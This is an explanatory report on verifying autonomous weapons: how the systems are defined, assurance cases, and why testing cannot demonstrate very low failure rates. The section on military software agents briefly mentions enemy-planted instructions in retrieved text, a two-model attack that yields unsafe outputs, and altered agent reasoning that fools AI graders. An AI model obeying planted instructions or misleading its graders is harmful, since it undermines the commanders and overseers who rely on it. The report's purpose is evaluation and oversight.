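# Verification and human oversight of fast autonomous military systems

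## What fast autonomous weapons are and what verifying them means

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (use force against) targets without further human action. Many of these weapons exist to stop missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a crew to assess each one, and other parts of warfare now face the same time pressure. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 includes a warning that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A person who cannot examine an engagement as it happens has to rely on what others established about the weapon beforehand, through tests, calculations, built-in limits and operator training.

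A weapon's appearance and sophistication don't determine whether it belongs in this category. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), found that existing examples generally run on simple fixed rules, without artificial intelligence (AI). It cites a non-exhaustive 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention. In another 50, the machine recognised possible targets and a person decided whether to attack.

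### Four kinds of system

Air defence systems on ships and around bases detect incoming missiles, rockets, mortar rounds, aircraft and drones, and in their automatic modes they fire without waiting for approval. The control program can be very simple. As the ICRC describes it, the weapon fires if an object is moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain trajectory. Crews mostly use the automatic mode for limited periods, and a supervisor can usually stop it, but some of these systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

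Active protection systems do the same job for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Sensors detect an approaching missile or projectile and the system intercepts it close to the vehicle, which leaves the crew even less time than a ship's crew would have.

Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming, distance or a hill can cut, but some can now finish an attack without it. After losing the connection, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a cross between a missile and a drone), could keep pursuing a target that the operator had already picked, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could already detect enemy radars and attack them on its own. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, has similar independence,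 and it reportedly uses AI to choose among targets. It remains unclear how independent the V2U is. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy of this kind and that the V2U comes closest, but a few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Software that proposes targets combines drone video, satellite images and other feeds to mark what may be worth attacking, but it does not fire weapons itself. The U.S. military uses the Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting, and made it a permanent programme in March 2026. Ukraine's Delta merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians into one picture of the battlefield. People may have time to review any single target, but the number of targets puts them under pressure.

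### Who selects the target

Much of the debate borrows its terms from *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. A group must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model. A missile that finds its target only after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

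Two other common terms describe the supervisor's position. A system with a human in the loop cannot engage until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop engages unless a person stops it in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to supervised ones, and reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop. The match is only rough. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon that American policy calls autonomous may still have a person watching it. And when a missile finds its target after launch, a person has approved the launch but not the specific object the seeker selects.

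Someone also has to establish whether a human is in fact on the loop. According to the ICRC, the supervisor must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. A drone that has lost its link has no human on the loop, even if its manual describes human supervision. The American definition of a supervised weapon similarly requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether the operator can do that depends on how many seconds the engagement leaves.

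### Where the definitions are in dispute

A weapon's category can depend on the operator's orders as much as on its engineering. The American company Anduril sells drones called Altius, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Just Security reports that the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. Inspecting the airframe would not show which description is right. This makes verification harder, because a change of orders can move the weapon into another category after testing. New software can do the same. The ICRC warned in 2019 that an upgrade alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

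Analysts also disagree about what counts as the weapon. Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, argue that the choice of what to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. They would call any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself an autonomous weapon system, whether it sits inside a munition or runs on a server. A more modest proposal in Just Security would keep the existing categories and specify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined. Both were written with a deadline in view, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement, which leaves the January 2023 wording in use.

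Governments have come closer to agreeing on how to describe these weapons than on what should follow from that description. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. On 4 September, a UN group of governmental experts adopted a report on its sessions since 2024, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Going by the Greek wording in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the experts described these systems as one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That description covers drones that hunt as a group, but less obviously the software behind them. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, uses the headline "Consensus Without Agreement?" for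 the outcome.

The terms the experts left out matter more for verification. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the terms missing from the final version, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a new treaty, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check its list against the drafts. In November the existing treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument but, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports, did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

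### What a verifier checks

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For example, the specification for a ship's gun might require it to fire only at objects approaching faster than 300 metres a second. To verify the gun, engineers check that it obeys that rule. To validate it, they also need to know whether, in the waters where the navy plans to sail, a gun that obeys the rule protects the ship without hitting anything else. If 300 is a bad threshold, the gun can pass verification and fail validation.

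Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The ICRC treats it as a measure of how often a system fails and distinguishes it from predictability, which is knowledge of how the system will function, and with what effects, in a particular circumstance. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be highly reliable, going off every time something heavy enough steps on it, and anyone can describe its mechanism in advance, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. Similarly, a radar-hunting drone may attack only the correct type of radar signal, every time, but its user still cannot tell which radar it will strike, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

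High reliability therefore does not rule out an unintended engagement, meaning a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. A weapon's apparent reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense includes failures caused by coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under that definition, a missile that chases a decoy has failed even if every component worked as designed. A manufacturer who counts only malfunctions could report much higher reliability for the same missile.

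### Guarantees, and claims that nobody can check

A verifiable guarantee is a claim about a system that someone can establish before use, by proof or sufficient evidence, under stated assumptions. For example, if the ship's gun follows fixed rules, an engineer can work through the code and show that it never orders the gun to fire when the measured speed is below 300 metres a second. This guarantee assumes that the radar measures speed correctly, the processor executes the code as written, and nobody has tampered with the software.

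The claim "this gun will never fire at a friendly aircraft" may be true, but reading the code cannot establish it, because it depends on who flies near the ship, how fast, on what course and with what equipment switched on. A claim is practically unverifiable when it may be true but nobody can establish it with the trials, time, access or methods available. Narrowing the operating envelope (the stated conditions of place, weather, targets, interference and duration for which the claim is made) can sometimes make the claim verifiable. For example, the risk to friendly aircraft is much lower if the navy allows the automatic mode only in airspace it has closed to them, although somebody then has to make sure that the airspace is actually closed.

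Claims go unverified for different reasons, which need different remedies. One reason is that nobody can state the claim precisely. American policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Just Security describes a case where that flexibility is a problem. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If a drone then searches the area and destroys one of the tanks, the definitions do not settle whether it has engaged the group the commander selected or selected a target itself. A tester watching the strike therefore cannot record a pass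 or a fail, and more test flights would not help until somebody writes a rule for groups that break up.

Other claims are clear enough, but checking them would take too many trials or too much computation. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every input that an autonomous system might meet, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. For example, an encounter of a ship's defences might be described by ten features, such as the object's speed, height and heading, the sea state, the rain and the amount of jamming. If each feature could take only ten values, there would be ten billion different encounters, and running through them nonstop at one trial a minute would take about 19,000 years. Testers therefore sample or simulate, and then have to argue that the cases they skipped would have gone the same way. This is harder to argue for a learned component, which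 is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, because it has no programmer-written rules to show which cases are alike. It is harder still in war, because the enemy looks for the cases that the testers missed.

Other claims could be checked, or already have been, but the person who needs the answer has no access to the evidence. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, among them the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The drone's settings and mission records, if they survive, might show who is right, but outsiders do not have them. The case is not unusual. According to Anews' *Why is the world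 struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Disclosure would help in such cases, as would an inspector with the right to see the evidence, but better mathematics would not.

Officials can seldom wait to approve a weapon until every claim about it is guaranteed. The Department of Defense asks for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it, but its directive sets no numerical threshold. If a person cannot review an engagement as it happens, what must someone establish beforehand?

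## Turning reliability into claims that can be checked

Nobody can test the claim "this weapon is reliable", because it doesn't specify what the weapon has to do, in what conditions, and how often it may fail. A verifier first replaces it with claims that evidence could confirm or refute. One example is "the gun does not fire outside this sector", which a single shell fired outside the sector would refute.

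Good claims are hard to write. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who write down every detail may forbid the arm to touch objects but require it to grasp the tool. They may list the objects to avoid but miss one that someone later leaves on the bench. If they remove everything that looks untestable, the designer no longer knows what the arm should do.

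### The three parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument for why the evidence about a system supports the claims made about it. Each claim states how the system must behave and in what conditions. The evidence may include test results, mathematical proofs, and records of how engineers built the system or how it performed in earlier use. Safety engineers developed the method for critical software in fields such as aviation and medicine, and *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for autonomous military systems.

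Suppose that a gun shoots down 95 of 100 drones on a desert range in spring, and a navy wants to use it at a coastal base in winter. To use the 95 hits as evidence that the gun will work at the base, somebody has to argue that waves will not interfere with the radar, that the enemy's drones resemble the ones on the range, and that the base's crew will run the gun as well as the test crew did. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them give only the appearance of assurance. The argument is easy to skip because an auditor who would notice a missing test report may still think that a file with a list of claims and many test results is complete.

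The usual argument is statistical and treats the trials as a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. This works only if testers know roughly how often each situation will come up in use. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, expect those frequencies to be unknown for autonomous systems even when there is no enemy. An enemy makes the problem worse. The Department of Defense notes that no data exist on how adversaries would behave in a future war, and that adversaries hide their plans and mislead observers.

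Reviewers can test the argument by writing down objections to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021), from a project that the British defence laboratory Dstl sponsored, provides templates for "defeaters", reasons why an argument might fail even if its evidence is true. For the coastal gun, a reviewer might object that all 100 test drones were the same model, or that the desert range had no seagulls. The developers then have to answer each objection or leave it on record as unanswered.

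### A worked example

Consider an automatic gun that protects a base by firing at small drones without waiting for approval. All the numbers that follow are invented.

The first step is to define the gun's operating envelope, the conditions under which the claims apply. The gun covers a sector 90 degrees wide and two kilometres deep, which a public road crosses. It works in winds up to 15 metres a second, against drones lighter than 25 kilograms that approach at 10 to 50 metres a second. The claims assume that the enemy may jam satellite navigation but not the gun's radar, and that friendly aircraft carry working transponders, which are radio devices that identify them. The automatic mode runs for at most two hours at a time. If the enemy does jam the radar, the claims no longer apply, so the crew needs some way of noticing.

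The next step is to define failure. The gun fails if it fires at anything other than a hostile drone, including a decoy balloon, or if a hostile drone comes within 200 metres of the fence. The first kind of failure is called an unintended engagement.

Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. The radar easily separates a fast vehicle from the ground behind it. When it is set to detect slow vehicles, wind can cause false alarms, and raising the detection threshold prevents some of these but also misses some real targets. A stationary target may look exactly like its background. A slow drone would raise the same difficulty, so the gun needs a tolerable rate for each kind of failure. Whoever approves the gun must decide how many more missed drones to accept in order to prevent one shot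 at a friendly helicopter, because testing can't settle that question.

Each rate also needs a unit. If the approving official accepts one unintended engagement per 10,000 friendly aircraft that cross the sector, and 20 cross it each day while the gun is in automatic mode, one base would shoot at a friendly aircraft about every 500 days. Across fifty such bases, this would happen about every ten days. The failures might also happen together, because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, as Sparrow and colleagues point out.

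For comparison, they report that the military typically fields systems containing explosives and similar materials only after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. At a rate of one error per million crossings, the fifty bases would shoot at a friendly aircraft about once every 1,000 days. But the evidence for such a low rate has to come mostly from analysis, because nobody can run enough trials to confirm it directly.

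The example now yields a list of claims:

| Claim about the gun | How a tester could check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does not fire outside the sector | Compare the barrel's direction at every shot with the surveyed limits | Measurable |
| Stops firing within one second of the crew's order | Time it | Measurable |
| Stops 95% of listed drone types before they come within 200 metres | Fly those types at it | Measurable for those types only |
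| Shoots at no more than one in a million friendly aircraft | Count mistaken shots | Clear, but needs too many trials |
| Recognises drone types that the enemy has not yet built | Wait until they appear | Clear, but nobody can sample them now |
| Distinguishes a fighter from a civilian | No agreed answer key | No agreed test of correctness |
| Judges proportionality | No agreed answer key | No agreed test of correctness |

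The list needs both prohibitions and duties, because a gun that the crew never switched on would violate no prohibitions but would also protect nobody. Tate and colleagues cite a result from computer science that any claim of this kind breaks down into claims about what will not happen and claims about what must eventually happen.

A claim also determines what equipment the testers need. In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) works backwards from the finished assurance case to the arguments, the evidence, the measurements and finally the instruments. To check the sector claim, testers need a record of where the barrel pointed at each shot, so they have to fit an angle sensor and a clock before the trial.

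### Legal judgments have no answer key

An "oracle" is whatever testers use to judge whether a system behaved correctly. Tate and colleagues divide it into an answer key, a grader and a score. For the sector claim, the answer key is a pair of compass bearings, the grader is a program that compares them with the gun's log, and the score is pass or fail.

The claim about fighters and civilians matters if a commander wants to use the gun against the people who launch the drones. Testers could put actors on a range, some in enemy uniform and some in farm clothes, and count how often the software labels them correctly. That would measure whether it recognises clothes and weapons, but legal protection depends on more than those. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If a man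 in farm clothes carries a battery towards a parked drone, two lawyers watching the same video may disagree about whether the gun may fire, because the answer depends on what he means to do with the battery, which the video doesn't show.

Proportionality is even harder to turn into a claim that can be checked. The rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If the gun fires at a drone above the public road, engineers can estimate where the fragments will fall and how many people are likely to be there. But they have no common unit for comparing harm to those people with the loss of a fuel depot the drone might destroy, so two competent commanders could weigh them differently without either making an obvious mistake.

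Tate and colleagues allow a test's answer key, or oracle, to consist entirely of expert opinion, and they add that it is often easier to score behaviour afterwards than to know the best choice beforehand. It may be hard to pick a route through rough ground, for example, but anyone can see that a vehicle got stuck. A panel of military lawyers could certainly grade the gun's decisions, but if the lawyers agree with one another in only 80% of cases, it is unclear what a score of 80% would mean for the gun. Hindsight also helps less here than with the stuck vehicle, because lawfulness depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding, so the number of casualties does not settle whether the decision was lawful. The panel's grades would support a claim such as "agrees with these lawyers on these cases", which is much narrower than "judges proportionality".

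American testers have a similar problem with ethics. The Department of Defense acknowledges that requirements do not describe ethical behaviour in terms that can be tested empirically, and that there are no established standards for testing its five AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). In practice, a person can make the judgment in advance and give the gun a simpler rule to follow, such as not firing when fragments would land on the road. Testers can check whether the gun obeys that rule, but people still have to judge whether the rule was a good one.

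### Software agents weaken the link between tests and use

The gun in the example follows fixed rules, but armed forces are also buying software agents. These are programs built on large AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and keep a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

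In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether known methods could back such promises. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test behind each practice, keeping only those that the practice's description stated or directly implied. This left eight assumptions in four groups, and they concluded that agents weaken all eight.

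Specifiability is the ability to describe a system well enough in advance to design tests for it. Testers assume they can sort behaviour into classes and let one test stand for each, that they can specify the inputs, and that they know which tools and databases the system connects to. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, moving the unit that screens it. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class may see only the harmless one. An agent also picks its own sources while it runs, and an enemy may have planted instructions in the text it retrieves. Its connections can grow after approval, for example when an ally with different rules of engagement joins the network.

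The assumptions about stability are that repeated trials are independent samples of the same process, that old results stay valid until somebody declares a change, and that the goal stays the same. But each step of an agent's work feeds the next, so a small early difference can grow, and two staffs with the same problem may receive different plans. An agent's memory can change its behaviour without a change in software version, so nothing prompts anyone to retest it. An agent may also reorder its priorities because new intelligence arrived or because it misread the commander's intent, and an observer who sees only the new priorities cannot tell which.

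Composability means that tests of a system's parts indicate how the whole will behave. One agent might produce a workable supply plan and another a sound strike plan, but with different assumptions about where friendly forces are. The conflict appears only when somebody combines the plans. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a military system, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own.

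The last assumption, supervisability, is that a person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it. When agents delegate work to other agents, that person has more to watch and less time to do it. Approval rates are a poor measure of supervision because they rise both when the system improves and when approval becomes routine. Richard and colleagues name this assumption but do not assess how to restore it, since that would take experiments on human operators, which are outside their collection of testing practices. Promises of human oversight depend on this assumption, so their review leaves that part of the assurance case unresolved.

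They inferred all these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of testing methods, without testing any agents. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and secret programmes may have solved problems that public documents leave open. They establish that published methods do not justify broad claims about agents, which is weaker than showing that agents perform badly. This finding also applies less to the drone gun, which meets most of the assumptions about specifiability and stability because it has fixed rules, known inputs and no memory.

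### Narrower claims that evidence might support

For the three groups they do assess, Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims. One is that an agent is trustworthy for a particular role in a particular context. Makers of self-driving cars already state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and test within those limits. Battlefield conditions are harder to describe in advance, partly because the enemy influences them.

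Another claim is that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine. This means checking each step, including which tools the agent used and in what order. Some developers use a second AI model as the grader, but that model needs testing too. In one study the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

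A third option is to check high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent carries them out. This works better for a rule such as "no strike request without authorisation" than for a broad goal such as "support the commander's intent", because a program can test only what somebody has stated precisely.

Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Without that baseline, they can't tell a real change from noise. According to the review, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

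None of these claims amounts to "the system is reliable", and several depend on methods that nobody has yet validated for military command. Where evidence is missing, Richard and colleagues want someone named as responsible for the remaining uncertainty and a date or condition set for approval to lapse.

### Reliable for whom, and where

Even a measurable claim may be true at one base and false at another. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay on the ethics of such weapons, argues that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it, since asking whether it is reliable in general makes little sense. A rifle may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand will get better results than a novice.

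The essay responds to critics who argue that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to tell civilians from combatants. If reliability varies with the task, the place and the crew, then no single judgment applies to all such weapons. This is a fair point, and assurance cases already reflect it. The security company NCC Group (2024) says such a case shows whether a system is dependable "for a given application in a given environment".

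However, the same point creates more work for someone who has to verify a weapon in advance. If the drone gun will serve at four bases, in three seasons, with five crews, there are 60 combinations, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in another. The essay also makes the stronger claim that no laboratory test can determine how much a crew's training, or its response to jamming, will contribute to a weapon's reliability. If no other kind of test could do so either, it would be practically impossible to verify a claim about a weapon together with its crew before use.

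That would be too pessimistic, because testers can take the gun into the field with ordinary soldiers and include a standard of crew training in the operating envelope. Tate and colleagues suggest approving systems in stages, much as a driving licence covers some vehicles and not others. For a reconnaissance drone that struggles in high winds and near obstacles, officials might first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and only later for general use. This keeps the number of combinations manageable if commanders respect the limits. Conditions can also change during a mission, and the essay itself notes that a sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour.

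The comparison with the marine also fails for fast weapons. A marine can clear a rifle between shots, but the gun's crew can do very little once a drone is seconds away. Their skill matters earlier, when they maintain the radar, check that friendly transponders work and decide whether to switch on the automatic mode.

Their decision also depends on what they know about the area. The essay's example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radio sources and, like the radar-hunting drone mentioned earlier, can follow its rule perfectly and still do harm. If it hits a civilian transmitter, then according to the essay, the people who used it in the wrong place are to blame. A manufacturer can verify how the missile selects its target, but the crew has to check, at launch, the claim that no civilian transmitter is in its field of view. If their information about the area is a day old,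 they may be unable to check it.

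## How many trials a reliability figure needs

Two of the claims about the drone gun differ mainly in their numbers: it stops 95% of the drones on a list of known types, and it shoots at no more than one in a million friendly aircraft. Testers could check the first claim in a few weeks on a range, but they would need centuries to check the second at a single base.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose that the gun fails in a fraction p of its engagements and that no engagement affects the next. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad gun can be lucky, so testers decide how much luck to allow for. They call this α, and run enough trials that a gun with failure probability p would pass them all with a probability of at most α:

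(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). Testers often set α at 5%, which they call 95% confidence. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the minimum n is roughly 3/p.

| Claim at 95% confidence: fails at most | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 time in 100 | 299 | 473 |
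| 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 time in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The 95% confidence means that a gun that fails more than once in 1,000 engagements would pass all 2,995 trials less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the gun is good, which would also depend on how likely it was to be good before testing. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of trials by about half, to 4,603, while showing a tenfold lower failure rate at 95% confidence takes ten times as many trials.

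For friendly aircraft, p is one in a million, so about three million would have to pass without the gun firing at any of them. At 20 crossings a day, that would take about 410 years. Fifty bases could finish in about eight years, but their crews would be operating an unproven gun beneath friendly aircraft throughout.

The last column of the table comes from adding the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the probability of none. Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, and extend the series to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. The gun then has two ways to pass, and one with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. When a test includes several failures, the reliability testers can claim is also lower than the score. The gun that shot down 95 of 100 drones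 in the desert scored 95%, but at 95% confidence testers can claim only about 90%.

### Errors per decision and errors per day

A low rate of errors per decision can still mean frequent errors if the system works fast. If targeting software errs once in 10,000 decisions and makes 1,000 decisions a day, it will err about every ten days. The drone gun in the earlier example, with 20 crossings a day, would err about every 500 days at the same error rate.

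Speed also makes the evidence harder to collect. To show with 95% confidence that errors average at least ten days apart, testers need about 30 days' worth of decisions without an error. They need about three years' worth to show that errors average at least a year apart. A computer can replay recorded decisions faster than they originally arrived, but someone still has to determine whether each answer was right. If that takes an analyst ten minutes per target, checking 30,000 answers takes 5,000 hours.

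Butler and Finelli gave a formula for this relation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). They wanted to know what it would take to test aircraft controls, for which engineers may require a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A flight control system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 on such a flight, so to meet that requirement it can fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

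### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

A system that meets this standard runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the software received only one input an hour and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy would fall to about 32 years. Butler and Finelli considered that optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

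Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by testing the software, repairing each fault as it appears, and using the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program from an earlier experiment and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

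Military software shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. They explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

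Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the versions fail independently, a system with one input a second will have two versions fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. Testing whether the versions fail independently takes as many trials as testing the reliability of the combination, so a second and third version may well improve a weapon without making its failure rate easier to establish.

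Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by considering an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer with no other evidence who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without one.

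Testing can still be useful for weapons despite these results, because few weapons have to meet the standard for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, since a simple, conservative design may be safer but leave its users more exposed to the enemy. If each trial means flying a drone at a gun, demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100 is affordable, and one in 1,000 is expensive but possible. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the one-in-a-million rate that the armed forces typically want for explosives. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

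### Showing that a machine is better than a person

Supporters of autonomous weapons often claim that machines will make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The best-known estimate of what it takes to prove such a claim comes from research on driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares driverless cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for trials without a failure, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

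But this figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars are 20% safer than people, some deaths will still occur, and testers need enough of them to tell the two death rates apart. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet. A test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising this chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer. More common events are much easier to measure. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take the fleet about a month, would show that the cars crash no more often than people do.

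*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the well-known mileage estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. The 5 billion miles would involve about 43 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation acceptable above 30.

The same formula applies to weapons. Suppose gun crews make a mistaken shot in one engagement in 1,000, and the automatic mode makes 20% fewer. To show that difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it, testers would need about 124,000 engagements. They would also have to know the crews' error rate exactly, which nobody does for rare mistakes in war. Showing only that the automatic mode's rate is at most one in 1,000, with the same confidence, would take 2,995 engagements without a mistaken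 shot.

### Three assumptions behind the numbers

All these figures depend on the trials being independent, on the test conditions matching those of use, and on the software staying the same.

Trials can be dependent without anyone noticing. If a gun's radar correctly classifies an approaching aircraft ten times a second for ten seconds, the log records 100 correct decisions, all about one aircraft on one course in one kind of weather. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" for such successive decisions. If results come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, 3,000 trials count as only 300, and the claim they support weakens from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly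 Correlated Tests*, account for some of this dependence by giving the software a separate probability of failing immediately after a failure.

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with what the records leave out. In their example, a monitor in a driverless car either lets the car proceed or makes it brake. A log that records only "failure" does not show whether the monitor braked for nothing or missed a danger, and they found that even cautious use of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Even a detailed log may leave doubt about whether the monitor was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked. Judging whether a decision was right is probably harder with a weapon, since a shot can destroy the evidence of what the target was.

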